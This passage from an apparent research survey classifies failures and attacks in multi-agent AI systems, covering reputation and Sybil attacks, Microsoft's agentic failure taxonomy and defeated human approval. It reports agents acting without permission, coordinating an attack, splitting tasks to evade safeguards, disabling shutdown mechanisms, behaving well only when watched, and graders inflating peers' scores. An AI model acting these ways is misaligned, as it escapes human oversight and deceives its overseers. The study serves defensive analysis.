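| Both act | 3, 3 | −0.10, 0.10 |

Each of these agents is corrigible if the other is switched off. A nation's system then expects 5 from waiting and 4 from acting, and an advertising agent expects 0.49 and 0.48. But once the other agent acts, waiting is worse. An advertising agent that waits lets the manager run only the other campaign, which the waiting agent expects to do badly. Both agents therefore act without permission, although each expects a better result if both wait.

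The example of the two nations is easier to repair than the advertising one. If each nation's system expects the other to wait, neither gains by acting, so a reliable exchange of messages might be enough. In the advertising example, the first agent would prefer to act even if it knew that the second would wait (0.41 against 0.39), so exchanging messages wouldn't help unless the agents could also make binding commitments.

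The advertising example may look contrived, because 0.48 is only just below the limit of 0.5. The general result in the paper shows that it isn't. If the second campaign is going to run anyway, the first agent should consider only the difference that its own campaign makes:

z = (0.4u₁ + 0.6u₂) − u₂ = 0.4(u₁ − u₂).

The first agent believes z has a mean of 0.4 × (0.48 + 0.48) = 0.384 and a variance of 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32. It would wait only if the mean were at most 0.32/2 = 0.16, and the mean is far above that. The same calculation applies to the second agent, so each prefers to act if the other does, whenever each values its own campaign at v and the other's at −v, with v above 0.3. Agents with v between 0.3 and 0.5 would all pass a corrigibility test if tested alone.

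If the values of the two actions simply add up, z equals u₁, so the second agent makes no difference and corrigibility carries over to groups of any size. Agrawal and colleagues call this case "knife-edge" because a small bonus for acting together can break it. For an agent with μ = 0.4, a bonus of 0.15 raises the relevant mean to 0.55, which is over the limit.

The main analysis covers two agents that choose simultaneously, without communicating, under one overseer, and that defer because they expect to benefit from it. If the firm's software blocked any campaign launch the manager had not approved, neither agent could pre-empt the other, whatever it expected.

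### Attacks by a group, attacks through a group, and accidents

Agents can carry out an attack as a group. In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that hackers had used Claude for a cyber-espionage campaign. According to Anderson, they split the work into harmless-looking tasks for separate agents, so Anthropic's safeguards didn't recognise the campaign. A monitor that reads each agent's record separately is poorly suited to detecting this kind of attack. Agents may also work together without a human organiser. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated communicated with one another, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

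In other attacks, the group is the victim and its ordinary messages carry the attack. Hammond and colleagues cite an experiment in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size. If the number of affected agents doubled at every step, for example, 20 steps would be enough to reach a million (2²⁰ ≈ 1.05 million). The priority is then to cut the links between agents quickly, since a defender who waits for a tenth of the network to fail has only three or four steps left. Anderson cites newer research that found the spread of misaligned ideas between agents easy to prevent at present, but suspects that researchers may not yet know how to simulate it realistically. (Attacks that use false identities or bought reputations exploit the way agents decide whom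 to trust, and have classifications of their own.)

Groups of agents can also fail when nobody attacks them. Hammond and colleagues had GPT-3.5 rewrite 100 news articles repeatedly in different styles, then tested whether it could still answer factual questions about them. The share of correct answers fell from about 96 per cent to under 60 per cent by the eighth rewrite. Small errors could have accumulated to cause this drop, and no model had a reason to mislead anyone. In one of Anthropic's experiments, agents that shared a job queue with limited capacity each set up programs to request a place up to 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. Limiting how often each agent may send requests would probably solve this problem, whereas looking for a culprit would not help.

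### Is it one agent's failure, repeated?

Some of these failures may seem to have little to do with groups. If one agent floods a queue, a hundred copies will flood it a hundred times over, and the remedy is to fix the model. Manheim similarly holds that every failure between agents is also a single-agent failure.

Copies of a model behave alike. When Anthropic started 30 agents on a shared software project, 18 of them independently chose the same name, "mvp-game-loop", for their working copy of the code. Other agents, free to write about anything, repeatedly titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the agents all adopted the same strategy and then defected at the same time. Anthropic expects more variety in real use, where agents have different histories and come from different companies.

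But similarity between agents changes the risk even if the flaw belongs to a single model. Suppose 100 hospitals each use an agent that has a 1 per cent chance of cancelling its glove order in a given week. If the agents err independently, about one hospital a week runs short, and the chance that half of them run short together is practically zero. If the agents are copies that react identically to the same news, all 100 cancel together in about one week out of a hundred. The average number of failures is the same in both cases, and so is the 1 per cent failure rate that testers would find in any one agent. But when the copies fail, the glove factories lose all these orders and every hospital runs short in the same week.

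Anderson distinguishes misbehaviour that spreads between agents from misbehaviour that many agents pick up from something they all read, such as a popular website or a company's shared code. Isolating the agents from one another would stop the first kind but have no effect on the second.

Repetition doesn't explain other results. The two driving models failed because they differed, and two copies of either would have cleared the road. In the hidden profile task, an agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the groups' errors came from how they shared and weighed information. One could still blame each member for giving in to the majority, but testing an agent alone would never reveal that habit. Anderson also cites a study in which organisations of AI agents often behaved less ethically than the same model alone.

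An experimenter could separate these cases by running the task with one agent, with several copies of it, and with a mixture of models. If the single agent already fails, retraining it should help every copy. If only the copies fail, using a variety of models may help. The hospitals could, for instance, buy their agents from several developers. But agents from different developers are more likely to follow incompatible conventions, as the two driving models did. The hospitals would want their agents to share a definition of "urgent" without all marking every order urgent at the same time.

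## How are attacks on trust classified?

Attacks on trust target different kinds of evidence, and researchers have mostly classified them separately. For example, an attacker could mislead a hospital choosing among unfamiliar glove suppliers by faking a reputation, exaggerating an agent's abilities, borrowing an identity, or getting a tired manager to approve the wrong order. The classes for attacks on reputation are the oldest, and most of them apply to AI agents with little change.

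### Attacks on reputation systems

Hoffman, Zage and Nita-Rotaru (2009), in *A Survey of Attack and Defense Techniques for Reputation Systems*, divide a reputation system into three components. The formulation is the rule that turns feedback into a score, such as adding one for each thumbs-up and subtracting one for each thumbs-down. The calculation is the procedure that applies the rule, on one central computer or across many. Dissemination gets the scores to the people who need them. For each class of attack, they identify which components it exploits:

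| Attack | What the attacker does | Main component exploited | Example in the glove market |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-promotion | Falsely raises its own reputation | Formulation | A supplier praises itself from false buyer accounts |
| Whitewashing | Escapes a bad reputation, usually by returning under a new identity | Formulation | A supplier sells torn gloves, closes its account and reopens under another name |
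| Slandering | Gives false reports to lower someone else's reputation | Formulation | A supplier posts invented complaints about a rival |
| Orchestrated attack | Coordinates several attackers who combine these strategies | Formulation, sometimes the others | Two groups of suppliers take turns cheating and rebuilding their scores |
| Denial of service | Stops the system from producing or delivering scores, or shuts victims out by ruining theirs | Calculation and dissemination | Somebody overloads the ratings site on the day hospitals place their orders |

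This framework shows how a defence against one attack can make another easier. If a marketplace counts only complaints, a newcomer's record looks as good as that of a supplier with ten good years, so a supplier with a bad record can whitewash it by rejoining under a new name. If the marketplace counts only praise, nobody can slander a rival, but honest buyers can't warn each other. A score that drops sharply after one complaint punishes cheats quickly but also makes slander more effective.

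Hoffman and colleagues treat a Sybil attack, in which one party poses as many, as a means to several of the five classes of attack, not as a class itself. False identities can praise their owner, slander a rival or replace a ruined account. The classes do not all describe the same aspect of an attack. "Orchestrated" refers to how the attackers organise themselves and "slandering" to what they do, so an analyst should record both aspects.

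Orchestrated attacks are the hardest to detect. A marketplace can look for accounts that deal almost exclusively with one another, but members of a well-organised group may never deal with one another directly. Hoffman and colleagues consider a perfect defence an open problem.

### The price of a false identity

Suppose the marketplace replaces its thumbs with scores from 1 to 5, and a poor supplier has 20 honest ratings that average 2. If it adds n false identities that each give it a 5, its average becomes

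(20 × 2 + 5n) / (20 + n).

With 20 false identities, the average is 140/40 = 3.5. It takes 40 to reach 4 and 100 to reach 4.5.

If a score of 3.5 brings in an extra $500 of profit and the attack takes 20 false identities, it is profitable as long as each identity costs less than $25. A supplier with 200 honest ratings would need 200 false ones for the same effect, so a fee per identity protects well-reviewed suppliers' scores much better than newcomers'. A rival could ruin the score of a supplier with two reviews by buying a few accounts.

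A fee per identity has other weaknesses. The supplier can reuse its 20 accounts to promote a second product at no extra cost, so a fee per rating would deter it more. Honest buyers also have to pay, and $30 might keep away a clinic that orders twice a year, though a large hospital would hardly notice it.

The marketplace could instead accept ratings only from buyers who can prove a purchase, but the supplier could then buy gloves from itself. It would lose only the marketplace's commission, so at 5 per cent, 20 purchases of $100 would cost it $100 in total.

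Changing the formulation, such as by using the median rating, also helps up to a point. If all 20 honest ratings were 2, the median would stay at 2 with 19 false ratings of 5 but rise to 5 with 21.

### Ratings of AI agents

Real identities for AI agents can cost far less than $25. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines ERC-8004, a standard that lets anyone register an AI agent on a blockchain (a shared public ledger) and rate other people's agents. Between January and May 2026, more than 170,000 agents were registered on the three blockchains in the study.

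| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median cost of making or destroying a reputation | 5.5 cents | 0.42 cents | 0.27 cents |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no valid feedback once flagged reviews are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

The glove supplier's campaign would cost $1.10, even at 5.5 cents for each of its 20 false identities. The standard forbids owners to rate their own agents, but it doesn't detect owners who do so from another account. The flags depend on signs of coordinated behaviour, so some flagged accounts may belong to separate people. The pattern is still strong enough to support Xiong and colleagues' conclusion that these scores can't currently serve as a trust signal.

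One response is to detect the false accounts. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends looking for clusters of accounts with similar details and behaviour, as online shops do to catch fake reviews. Another is to limit what a score can unlock. *AgentValve* (2026) cites measurements in which a single top rating was enough to lift the median rated agent's score above 90, and warns that a buyer who pays based on such a score may risk an unlimited amount. If the hospital capped its first order from any new supplier at $500, it could lose no more than that to a supplier with a bought reputation, though the supplier could do the same to many other hospitals.

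A system can also build ratings from payments instead of opinions. In *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a provider earns standing with a buyer only through chains of payments that connect it to people the buyer already trusts. One version uses the maximum flow through the payment network, where the amount paid along each link limits how much can pass through it. If honest buyers have paid a ring of false accounts $40 in total, payments within the ring can't raise the flow into it above $40, however many accounts join.

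Ramji and colleagues tested their methods on 66 million payments by AI agents, worth $6.1 million. To manipulate the ratings, simulated attackers had to spend the equivalent of 20 per cent of the total spending of the 813 buyers in the test. That made manipulation about 23 times harder than under collaborative filtering, which rates providers by what similar buyers chose. The protection disadvantages honest newcomers, because they too start with no payments from anyone the buyer trusts.

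### When one agent hires another

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) distinguishes an agent's reputation, which is the public record of its past work, from trust, which is a private judgement about the agent for a particular task. A hospital might therefore trust a well-reviewed agent to order bandages but not to choose heart valves.

One taxonomy groups attacks by the attacker's role. An agent that accepts a task may steal data or return subtly corrupted results. A client that assigns a task may falsely report that the agent failed, which Hoffman and colleagues call slander. Sybil attacks and collusion are classified at the level of the wider ecosystem. This grouping helps assign responsibility for defence. For example, a hospital can restrict what a hired agent can read, but only the marketplace is likely to detect that two hundred buyers share an owner.

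An agent can also inflate its reputation without any false reports, by accepting mostly easy work. Suppose it handles 490 simple orders perfectly and fails half of its 10 difficult ones. Its overall success rate is accurately reported as 99 per cent, but its success rate on difficult orders is only 50 per cent. Tomašev and colleagues suggest replacing the single score with a portfolio of signed credentials, each for a specific skill. That would expose the weakness, provided the agents who sign the credentials are not Sybils.

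### False claims of ability

An agent with no history has to rely on its own description of what it can do. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) lists seven faults that a client may then encounter. The agent may crash, respond too late or not at all, refuse the task, or return partial work. The task may reach an agent with the wrong skill. The other two faults are harder to notice. The agent may give a "confident-wrong" answer, which is fluent, well formed and false, or its reliability may have drifted, usually because somebody updated the underlying model without updating the description.

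Confidently wrong answers do the most damage in chains of agents. If three agents in a row are each right 85 per cent of the time and fail independently, the final result is right only about 61 per cent of the time (0.85³). Agents with similar training tend to make the same mistakes, which limits how much a vote among several agents helps.

Mittal compares the situation to the economist George Akerlof's 1970 analysis of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one offer an average price. This is too low for owners of good cars, so they withdraw, and the average quality of the cars for sale falls. Likewise, an agent's developer has little reason to pay for reliability if an unreliable rival can publish the same description. Mittal proposes attaching evidence to each claim, testing agents on tasks with known answers, and having reputations expire when the model changes.

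Developers have a financial incentive to be honest only if sustaining a false claim costs more than it earns. Suppose a developer could earn $300 by falsely claiming its agent can verify sterilisation certificates. If clients catch half of such lies and the developer forfeits a $500 deposit each time, the expected penalty is $250, so lying is still profitable. A $700 deposit raises the expected penalty to $350, which makes lying unprofitable. Mittal concedes that the condition may be impossible to meet where nobody can devise a good test, or where a liar can return under a new name. The paper illustrates the argument with a simulation but includes no measurements from a live market.

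The argument also combines two different problems, lying and sincere error. The mathematical model assumes that every provider knows how good it is, but Mittal describes "confident-wrong" as a sincere mistake by an agent that misjudges itself. A deposit deters a liar but not an agent that misjudges itself, whereas a test with a known answer can catch both. Only the liar is an adversary, although a developer who learns of the mistake and keeps advertising the agent becomes one.

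### Checking who and what is calling

Ratings and test results are useful only if they describe the system that will do the work. If a supplier secretly replaces its agent's model, the existing ratings and results describe the old system. Attestation addresses this by providing evidence that a system is running a particular approved model or piece of software.

Nguyen and Husain (2026), in *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)*, combine attestation with four other layers of checks, which they call planes. They simulated a federation of organisations and ran 14 kinds of attack on five AI models, adding one plane at a time:

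| Plane | Question | Example of an attack | Attempts stopped, before and after adding the plane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Did the holder of a valid key sign the request? | A stranger without credentials asks for records | 20% → 100% |
| Trust | Does a recognised authority vouch for the key? | An impostor presents a certificate from outside the federation | 56% → 100% |
| Attestation | Are the model, tools and instructions the approved ones? | Somebody swaps the model | 0% → 100% |
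| Policy | May this caller take this action? | One organisation tells another to change its records | 16% → 71% |
| Accountability | Who did what? | Agents combine private data from two offices | Blocks nothing, but flags the request for review |

The swapped model shows why attestation matters. It simply did its job, so nothing in its behaviour would have warned a client.

The overall share of attacks stopped rose from 43 to 84 per cent, while agents completed legitimate tasks about as often as before. This average depends heavily on the list of attacks, which focused on the boundaries that the planes check. Prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in data, succeeded about half the time with or without the planes. The collusion result also barely changed, because the attack looked exactly like a legitimate task that needed both offices. The average would have been much lower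 if the list had included more attacks of these two kinds.

Nguyen and Husain's attestation also relies on a report from the computer that hosts the agent. The report can reveal an unauthorised change, but a dishonest host could send a false one. Secure hardware could make such reports harder to fake, though the prototype doesn't use any.

### Microsoft's taxonomy

The schemes above mostly concern dealings between strangers. *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems* (Bryan, Severi and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on what can go wrong inside a system of agents, through attack or accident. Microsoft's red team, whose job is to attack the company's own AI systems, published version 1.0 in April 2025.

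The team used failure mode and effects analysis. It began with failures from its own tests, refined the list with other groups at the company, and interviewed outside developers of agents. The result has 27 failure modes:

| | Security: loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability | Safety: harm to users or society |
|---|---|---|
| New with agents | 6, including impersonation of one agent by another | 4, including an organisation's loss of knowledge that it has handed over to agents |
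| Known before, but amplified by agents | 10, including false entries in an agent's memory | 7, including hallucination |

Memory poisoning is an example of amplification. A false entry in a chatbot's memory may make later answers wrong, while the same entry in a purchasing agent's memory may redirect later payments. One of the new modes, agent injection, includes an attack that closely resembles the Sybil attack. The attacker adds ten agents to a group that decides by consensus and has them all vote the same way.

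Separating new failures from amplified ones helps experienced security teams identify what they have not met before, but it doesn't help them much with repairs, and any "new" failure will eventually be familiar. The security and safety categories also overlap. "Excessive agency" is classified as a security failure, but in the example given, an agent dismisses an employee when a manager had only asked for advice. No attacker is involved, and the main harm is to the employee.

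Version 2.0 followed in June 2026. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) explains its seven additions:

| Added failure mode | Definition | Recommended defence |
|---|---|---|
| Supply chain compromise | An outside component, such as a plugin or prompt template, brings in instructions that change the agent's behaviour | List every component, verify its origin and fix its version |
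| Goal hijacking | Instructions that seem to belong to the task redirect the agent's final goal | Include it in every test programme |
| Trust escalation between agents | An agent claims a false identity or excessive permissions, and a coordinating agent believes it | Require cryptographic proof of identity; never grant powers because an agent claims a role |
| Visual attack | Something on a screen looks harmless to people but carries instructions for the agent | Include it in every test programme |
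| Session contamination | Material from early in a session biases later steps, though no single step looks wrong | Keep trusted and untrusted text apart; monitor the whole session |
| Plugin and protocol abuse | An attacker exploits the standard connections between agents and their tools | Check tool descriptions for hidden instructions; watch for changes |
| Disclosure of capabilities | The agent reveals its tools, its instructions or what triggers human approval | Include it in every test programme |

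Version 1.0 was largely a forecast. The second version draws on twelve months of tests against working systems, which confirmed some predictions and contradicted others. Outside events also supported the additions. During 2025, researchers recorded 99 vulnerabilities in software for the Model Context Protocol, the most common standard for connecting models to tools. After the agent framework OpenClaw launched in January 2026, investigators found 336 malicious plugins in its marketplace.

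Microsoft uses phrases such as "high frequency" to describe how often its testers exploited each weakness, but does not give counts or the number of tests. Skilled testers also choose attacks they expect to work. The findings are therefore good evidence that these failures are possible in deployed systems, but weaker evidence of how often criminals cause them.

### Failure of human approval

Microsoft's testers defeated human approval more consistently than any other safeguard. This safeguard fails either when the system never prompts anyone for approval or when a person approves something they would have refused if they had understood it.

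The second kind of failure can happen without anyone being careless. Suppose the purchasing agent sends its manager 200 requests a day. Reviewing them at two minutes each would take six hours and forty minutes, so the manager will start approving them without checking. If the agent asked only about the 12 that were large or hard to reverse, the manager could spend ten minutes on each and finish in two hours. Tomašev and colleagues call this problem alarm fatigue, and recommend that routine tasks run without interruption while uncertain or critical ones require a written justification. They also warn against using a human as a "moral crumple zone", someone who takes the blame for decisions they could not really control.

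Microsoft recommends several defences:

- Split a compound action into its parts before asking for approval.
- Base the summary that the person reads on the actions the software is about to take, not on the agent's description of them.
- Apply stricter approval to actions that are hard to undo or could do widespread damage.
- Let fixed rules decide when to ask, so that the decision doesn't depend on the model's judgement.
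- Monitor the number and pattern of requests for signs that somebody is trying to wear the reviewer down.

A fixed rule for the hospital should also add up related orders, so that two $6,000 orders for the same gloves would need approval as one $12,000 order.

### What can proof of identity show about values?

An agent's credentials show who it is, but not whether it can be trusted. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid credential while running a compromised model. Attestation can rule out some of these cases, but it shows only that the model is the one somebody approved. An untrustworthy model that passed its safety tests because it recognised them as tests would still pass attestation.

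Running the right model also does not guarantee that an agent will act correctly. Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) note in *AI Identity* that the same model can respond differently to the same input. A successful prompt injection may leave the agent's key, model and original instructions unchanged, so its credentials all remain valid while it follows an attacker's instructions. *Five Primitives for Governing Autonomous AI Agents at Runtime* (2026) argues that any agent whose actions nobody can list in advance needs limits on what it may do, as well as an identity.

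Identity still makes evidence about values easier to gather and use. If an agent can't change its name, its record stays attached to it, and its owner can't escape a bad reputation by starting again under a new name (whitewashing). A log can also show which agent placed a bad order. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9 per cent of organisations treated agents as having their own identities, while 45.6 per cent ran them on shared keys.

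What the credential identifies also matters. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent configured from it, the particular running copy, and the authority a person or organisation has delegated to it. Ten running copies of one model can each hold a genuine certificate. If the hospital asked all ten whether a supplier was reliable, the certificates would rule out impostors, but the ten answers might amount to little more than one opinion.

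## How can one tell which class a failure belongs to?

Suppose ten certified copies of one model all recommend the same glove supplier to a hospital, and the gloves tear. This may be a failure of the group, because the hospital counted one opinion ten times. It may be drift, if the model interprets "reliable" more loosely than it did in January. Or it may be optimisation against a measure, if the supplier wrote its product page to score well with that model. The torn gloves alone don't show which of these happened, and each needs a different repair.

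*Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) gives a similar example from software, in which two failures look the same to the user but need different fixes. If an agent keeps repeating a failed request and ignores the error message, its developer should limit the retries. If the request was valid but the outside service had changed, the developer should monitor that service.

### Five tests

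Five questions help separate the classes. What broke? Did the failure need an adversary? Would each step look acceptable on its own? Does the failure appear in one agent or only in a group? Would more data, a more independent check or a narrower claim repair it? The answers below are a synthesis of the research on each class, not a published scheme.

| Class | What broke | Adversary needed? | Each step acceptable alone? | Where it shows | Repair |
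|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimisation against a measure | The link between the proxy and the goal | Only in the adversarial variant | Often not; one deleted record can reveal it | In one agent | More data for some variants, otherwise a better or hidden measure |
| Drift | The meaning of a rule, or the weight of a value | No | Yes | In one agent, compared with its starting point | A fixed baseline, and evidence for each change |
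| Capture | The overseer's independence | Somebody gains, but nobody need intend it | Often; each report may be defensible | In the overseer's ties and its record across clients | Independent money, information, staff and criteria |
| Self-reference | The logic of the check | Not for limits on proof; usually when a system games a test | Yes, while the check is running | In one agent, checked and unchecked; or in a proof | A narrower claim, a separate checker or unpredictable audits |
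| Failures and attacks involving many agents | The relations between agents | Not for miscoordination; yes for a Sybil attack | Often | Only in the group | Different links, incentives or identity checks |

The hospital could run some of these tests on the torn-glove case. If a single copy of the agent also recommends the supplier, the group didn't create the error, though it made the recommendation look better supported than it was. If the agent rejects the supplier when given the January records and instructions, its standard has probably drifted. If the recommendation disappears when somebody rewrites the product page in plain words, the supplier was exploiting the way the agent scores pages.

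Asking what broke is the most informative way to tell which class a failure belongs to. Asking whether there was an adversary separates attacks from accidents but does little to separate the classes, since most include both. Asking whether each step looked reasonable on its own mainly identifies drift, but a captured auditor's reports may also look reasonable one at a time.

### Deception and confusion

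Some failures differ mainly in what happens inside the system. Young (2025), in *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion*, imagines two AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. Alpha, the confused one, has come to equate beauty with symmetry and bright colour, so it plants imported tulips in hexagons and readily explains why. Beta, the deceptive one, knows what its owner wants but aims to save effort, so it plants native flowers for the owner's visits and lets the garden go back to plain grass afterwards. Young also calls Alpha's condition "goal drift", but the definition covers any mismatch of goals, whether or not it developed gradually.

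The formal version uses four variables: the human's intended goal H, the agent's actual goal A, its behaviour B, and O, which is 1 when somebody is observing the agent and 0 otherwise. Mutual information, written I(X; Y), measures in bits how much knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. In confusion, I(H; A) is far below its maximum, so the intended goal reveals little about the actual one. In deception, behaviour reveals much less about the actual goal under observation than it does otherwise:

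I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0).

Suppose the hospital's priority for each order is equally likely to be price or quality, so learning it provides one bit of information. A confused agent chooses its own priority based on something irrelevant, such as whether the order number is odd or even, and acts on it. A deceptive agent chooses its priority the same way but follows the hospital's whenever somebody is watching.

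| Information shared, in bits | Aligned | Confused | Deceptive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended goal and actual goal | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Actual goal and behaviour when watched | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Actual goal and behaviour when unwatched | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The deceptive agent's goal is as wrong as the confused agent's, so an observer could not tell them apart by measuring the goal alone. The observer would also have to compare how the system behaves when it believes somebody is watching with how it behaves when it believes nobody is.

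Young argues that an evaluator who sees only how a system behaves when watched may be unable to tell the two failures apart. The garden story doesn't quite support this, because a visitor would find tulips in one garden and wild flowers in the other. An evaluator could also detect the confused purchasing agent, because it would ignore the hospital's priority in half of its orders. The two failures look alike only when the confused agent's mistake doesn't affect its test results. For instance, an agent that had learned to accept the first offer would pass every test in which the first offer was also the best.

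Mutual information also measures how strongly the two goals are connected, whether they agree or conflict. An agent that always pursued the opposite of the hospital's priority would score a full bit in every row of the table, just like an aligned agent. The analyst therefore still has to check that the two goals match.

Measuring an agent's actual goal is harder still. Young proposes starting with a simple simulated agent that collects two types of item. One type always earns a reward, while the other earns a larger one, but only when a cue in the environment indicates that nobody is evaluating the agent. Researchers could read the agent's preferences from the values it learns to assign to its actions. Young gives no results for this experiment and acknowledges that nobody can read the goals of a large language model so directly.

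The distinction helps show what existing evidence lacks. A chatbot that flatters its users may have come to value agreement, or it may recognize that the flattery is unwarranted and offer it only when it expects a rating. Transcripts of rated conversations fit both explanations. To tell them apart, researchers would have to vary whether the chatbot expects a rating.

### The case against sorting by intent

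Even that comparison wouldn't prove that a system meant to deceive anyone. Young's simulated agent might have learned to switch items in response to a cue, without any concept of an evaluator. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) borrow a scale from research on animals. A stick insect misleads predators with its body. A dog may whine at the door when it doesn't need to go out, because whining has got it into the garden before. A poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will then believe. Only the poker player is deceiving strategically, and to put a language model at that level, researchers have to know what it believed and wanted.

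Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind show how easily a failure can be misclassified. In one honesty test, a model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro falsely answered that everything was secure, but it also described its own posture and steady voice, as if it were writing a novel. In another case, the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. Gemini claimed to be Qwen so persistently that they suspect the instruction had changed what it believed, in which case it wasn't lying.

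If a model's written reasoning includes a plan to deceive, there is little doubt that the failure was deceptive. But researchers who relied only on written reasoning would classify a deceptive failure as honest whenever the model hadn't written down its plan.

*Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) compares a model's answers to two questions instead of relying on its written reasoning. The first is a complex question about a chain with one broken link, and the second is about that link alone. A model that gets only the second question right has failed to apply a fact it can evidently recover. The paper treats this as partial evidence of deception, and it seems to be no more than that, since a model might also lose track of a long question.

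The same doubt applies to more dramatic behaviour. *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials with thirteen models, several of which sometimes disabled a shutdown mechanism to finish a simple task. How often they did so depended on how strongly and clearly the prompt told them to allow shutdown. The description "disabled the shutdown mechanism" is accurate whether a model was protecting itself or was unsure which of two instructions took priority, as some of Ozer and Nti's coding agents may have been.

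### The case for it

The main argument for recording intent is that it affects whether a repair will last. Smith and colleagues point out that developers can measure flattery and train a model to do less of it. A model that deceives strategically might recognise the measurement and work around the training. The two models could produce identical transcripts in testing, but the developer should be much less confident in the repair of the deceptive one.

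It also matters whether an outsider caused the failure on purpose. *LumiMAS* (2025), a system for monitoring groups of agents, links prompt injection, false entries in an agent's memory and ordinary hallucination to the same failure mode, "task derailment". If a hospital responded to that label by training its agent to hallucinate less, an attacker's false memory entry would remain in place, and the attacker could add another.

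Payment records and account details may show that a supplier bought reviews on purpose, but there is usually no comparable evidence of a model's intentions. It therefore makes sense to classify a failure by its mechanism, as *AgentDoG2* does when it allows labels only for observable actions. Intent can be recorded in a separate field, along with the evidence for it and the option "unknown".

### Four hard cases

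Some failures seem to fit several classes. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) handles this by marking every failure mode in a record and then choosing one as primary. With the five classes, a second label is worth adding if the repair for the first would fix only part of the failure.

A failure can be drift even when an attacker steers it. Suppose a supplier asks the purchasing agent for a slightly larger exception each week, until the agent counts a supplier as "reliable" after one good delivery. The rule lost its original meaning through steps that each looked acceptable, so this is drift. The record should name the supplier as the cause, but the case needs no second label, because comparing the agent's standard with January's would reveal the change whoever was behind it. If the supplier knows the hospital's alarm threshold and stays just below it, the case also needs the label "optimisation against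 a measure", because a silent alarm no longer indicates safe behaviour. If the supplier rewrites the agent's memory in a single attack, the failure is not drift, even if the agent ends up with the same loose standard.

An AI grader that favours its own copies is better classed as a self-reference failure, because it is in effect marking its own work. It resembles capture, but nobody has influenced its money, information, staff or criteria. It may also be collusion, depending on the reason for the bias. Yang's *From Self-Preservation to Peer-Preservation* describes models that protect other models from shutdown, including by inflating their scores, often without any explicit incentive. Bias of that kind would also be collusion.

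An experimenter could tell the grader in half of the trials that a low score will lead to the copy's shutdown. If the bias is larger in those trials, the grader is probably protecting the copy. If it isn't, and rewriting the answers in another style removes the bias, the grader probably just favors its own writing style. An unrelated grader would help in both cases. Capture becomes relevant only if, say, the company whose model is being graded chose this grader because it was lenient.

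If an auditor is fooled because the agent noticed the test and behaved well only for that reason, the failure belongs to the self-reference class. The auditor doesn't need to establish whether the agent planned its good behaviour or merely reacted to a cue, because unannounced checks of real orders would help against both.

An honest auditor who is fooled this way has not been captured. If the auditor wanted to keep the contract and so let the developer choose the dates, the case needs both labels, because better tests don't help when the auditor has a reason not to run them.

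**False identities voting in a rule change.** Suppose the marketplace lets its members vote on what "reliable supplier" means. Of 150 hospitals, 120 want to keep the three-year rule and 30 want to accept a single good delivery. A supplier adds 200 false accounts, and the change passes by 230 votes to 120. This is a Sybil attack that led to capture, since the marketplace now judges suppliers by a criterion that one of them imposed. Both labels are necessary because closing the false accounts would leave the new rule in force, while restoring the old rule alone would leave the supplier free to call another vote. The case isn't semantic drift, because the rule's wording changed along with its meaning, and in one step.

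### Agreement between annotators

Rules for sorting cases are useful only if different people apply them the same way. The most widely used test case is MAST, the Multi-Agent System Failure Taxonomy, which Cemri and colleagues published in 2025. They studied traces, step-by-step records of what teams of language-model agents wrote and did during tasks they failed. They identified 14 failure modes in three categories: faults in the system's design, misalignment between agents, and faulty checking of the result. The modes include repeating steps, ignoring another agent's input, and stopping too early.

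Three annotators independently labelled 15 traces and reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.88. Cemri and colleagues then used a language model to label traces on a larger scale. Its labels matched the experts' with 94 per cent accuracy and a kappa of 0.77. The resulting dataset has about 1,600 traces.

A sample of 15 traces provides little information about rare modes. A mode that occurs in 2 per cent of traces has about a 74 per cent chance (0.98¹⁵) of not appearing in the sample. If it doesn't appear, the annotators can agree only that it is absent.

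Agreement has generally been lower in studies with more cases. Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, sorted 536 failures into four categories derived from MAST. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) had annotators identify the agent and the step responsible for each failure. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) used a separate taxonomy for AI agents that discuss medical cases. The studies use slightly different statistics, but all of them correct for chance:

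| Study | What the annotators labelled | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| MAST | Failure modes in 15 traces | 0.88 |
| Li and colleagues | Type of failure in 150 GitHub records and 80 from research papers | 0.65 and 0.72 |
| Luan and colleagues | Primary category of 536 failures | 0.62 |
| *Seeing the Whole Elephant* | Responsible agent; responsible step | 0.72; 0.64 |
| *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* | Nine failure modes in 330 cases | 0.65 to 0.88 |

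In the medical study, annotators agreed most on two failure modes, one of which was a wrong consensus suppressing a correct minority view (0.88). They agreed least on whether deference to authority had distorted the reasoning (0.65), which requires judging why an agent changed its mind.

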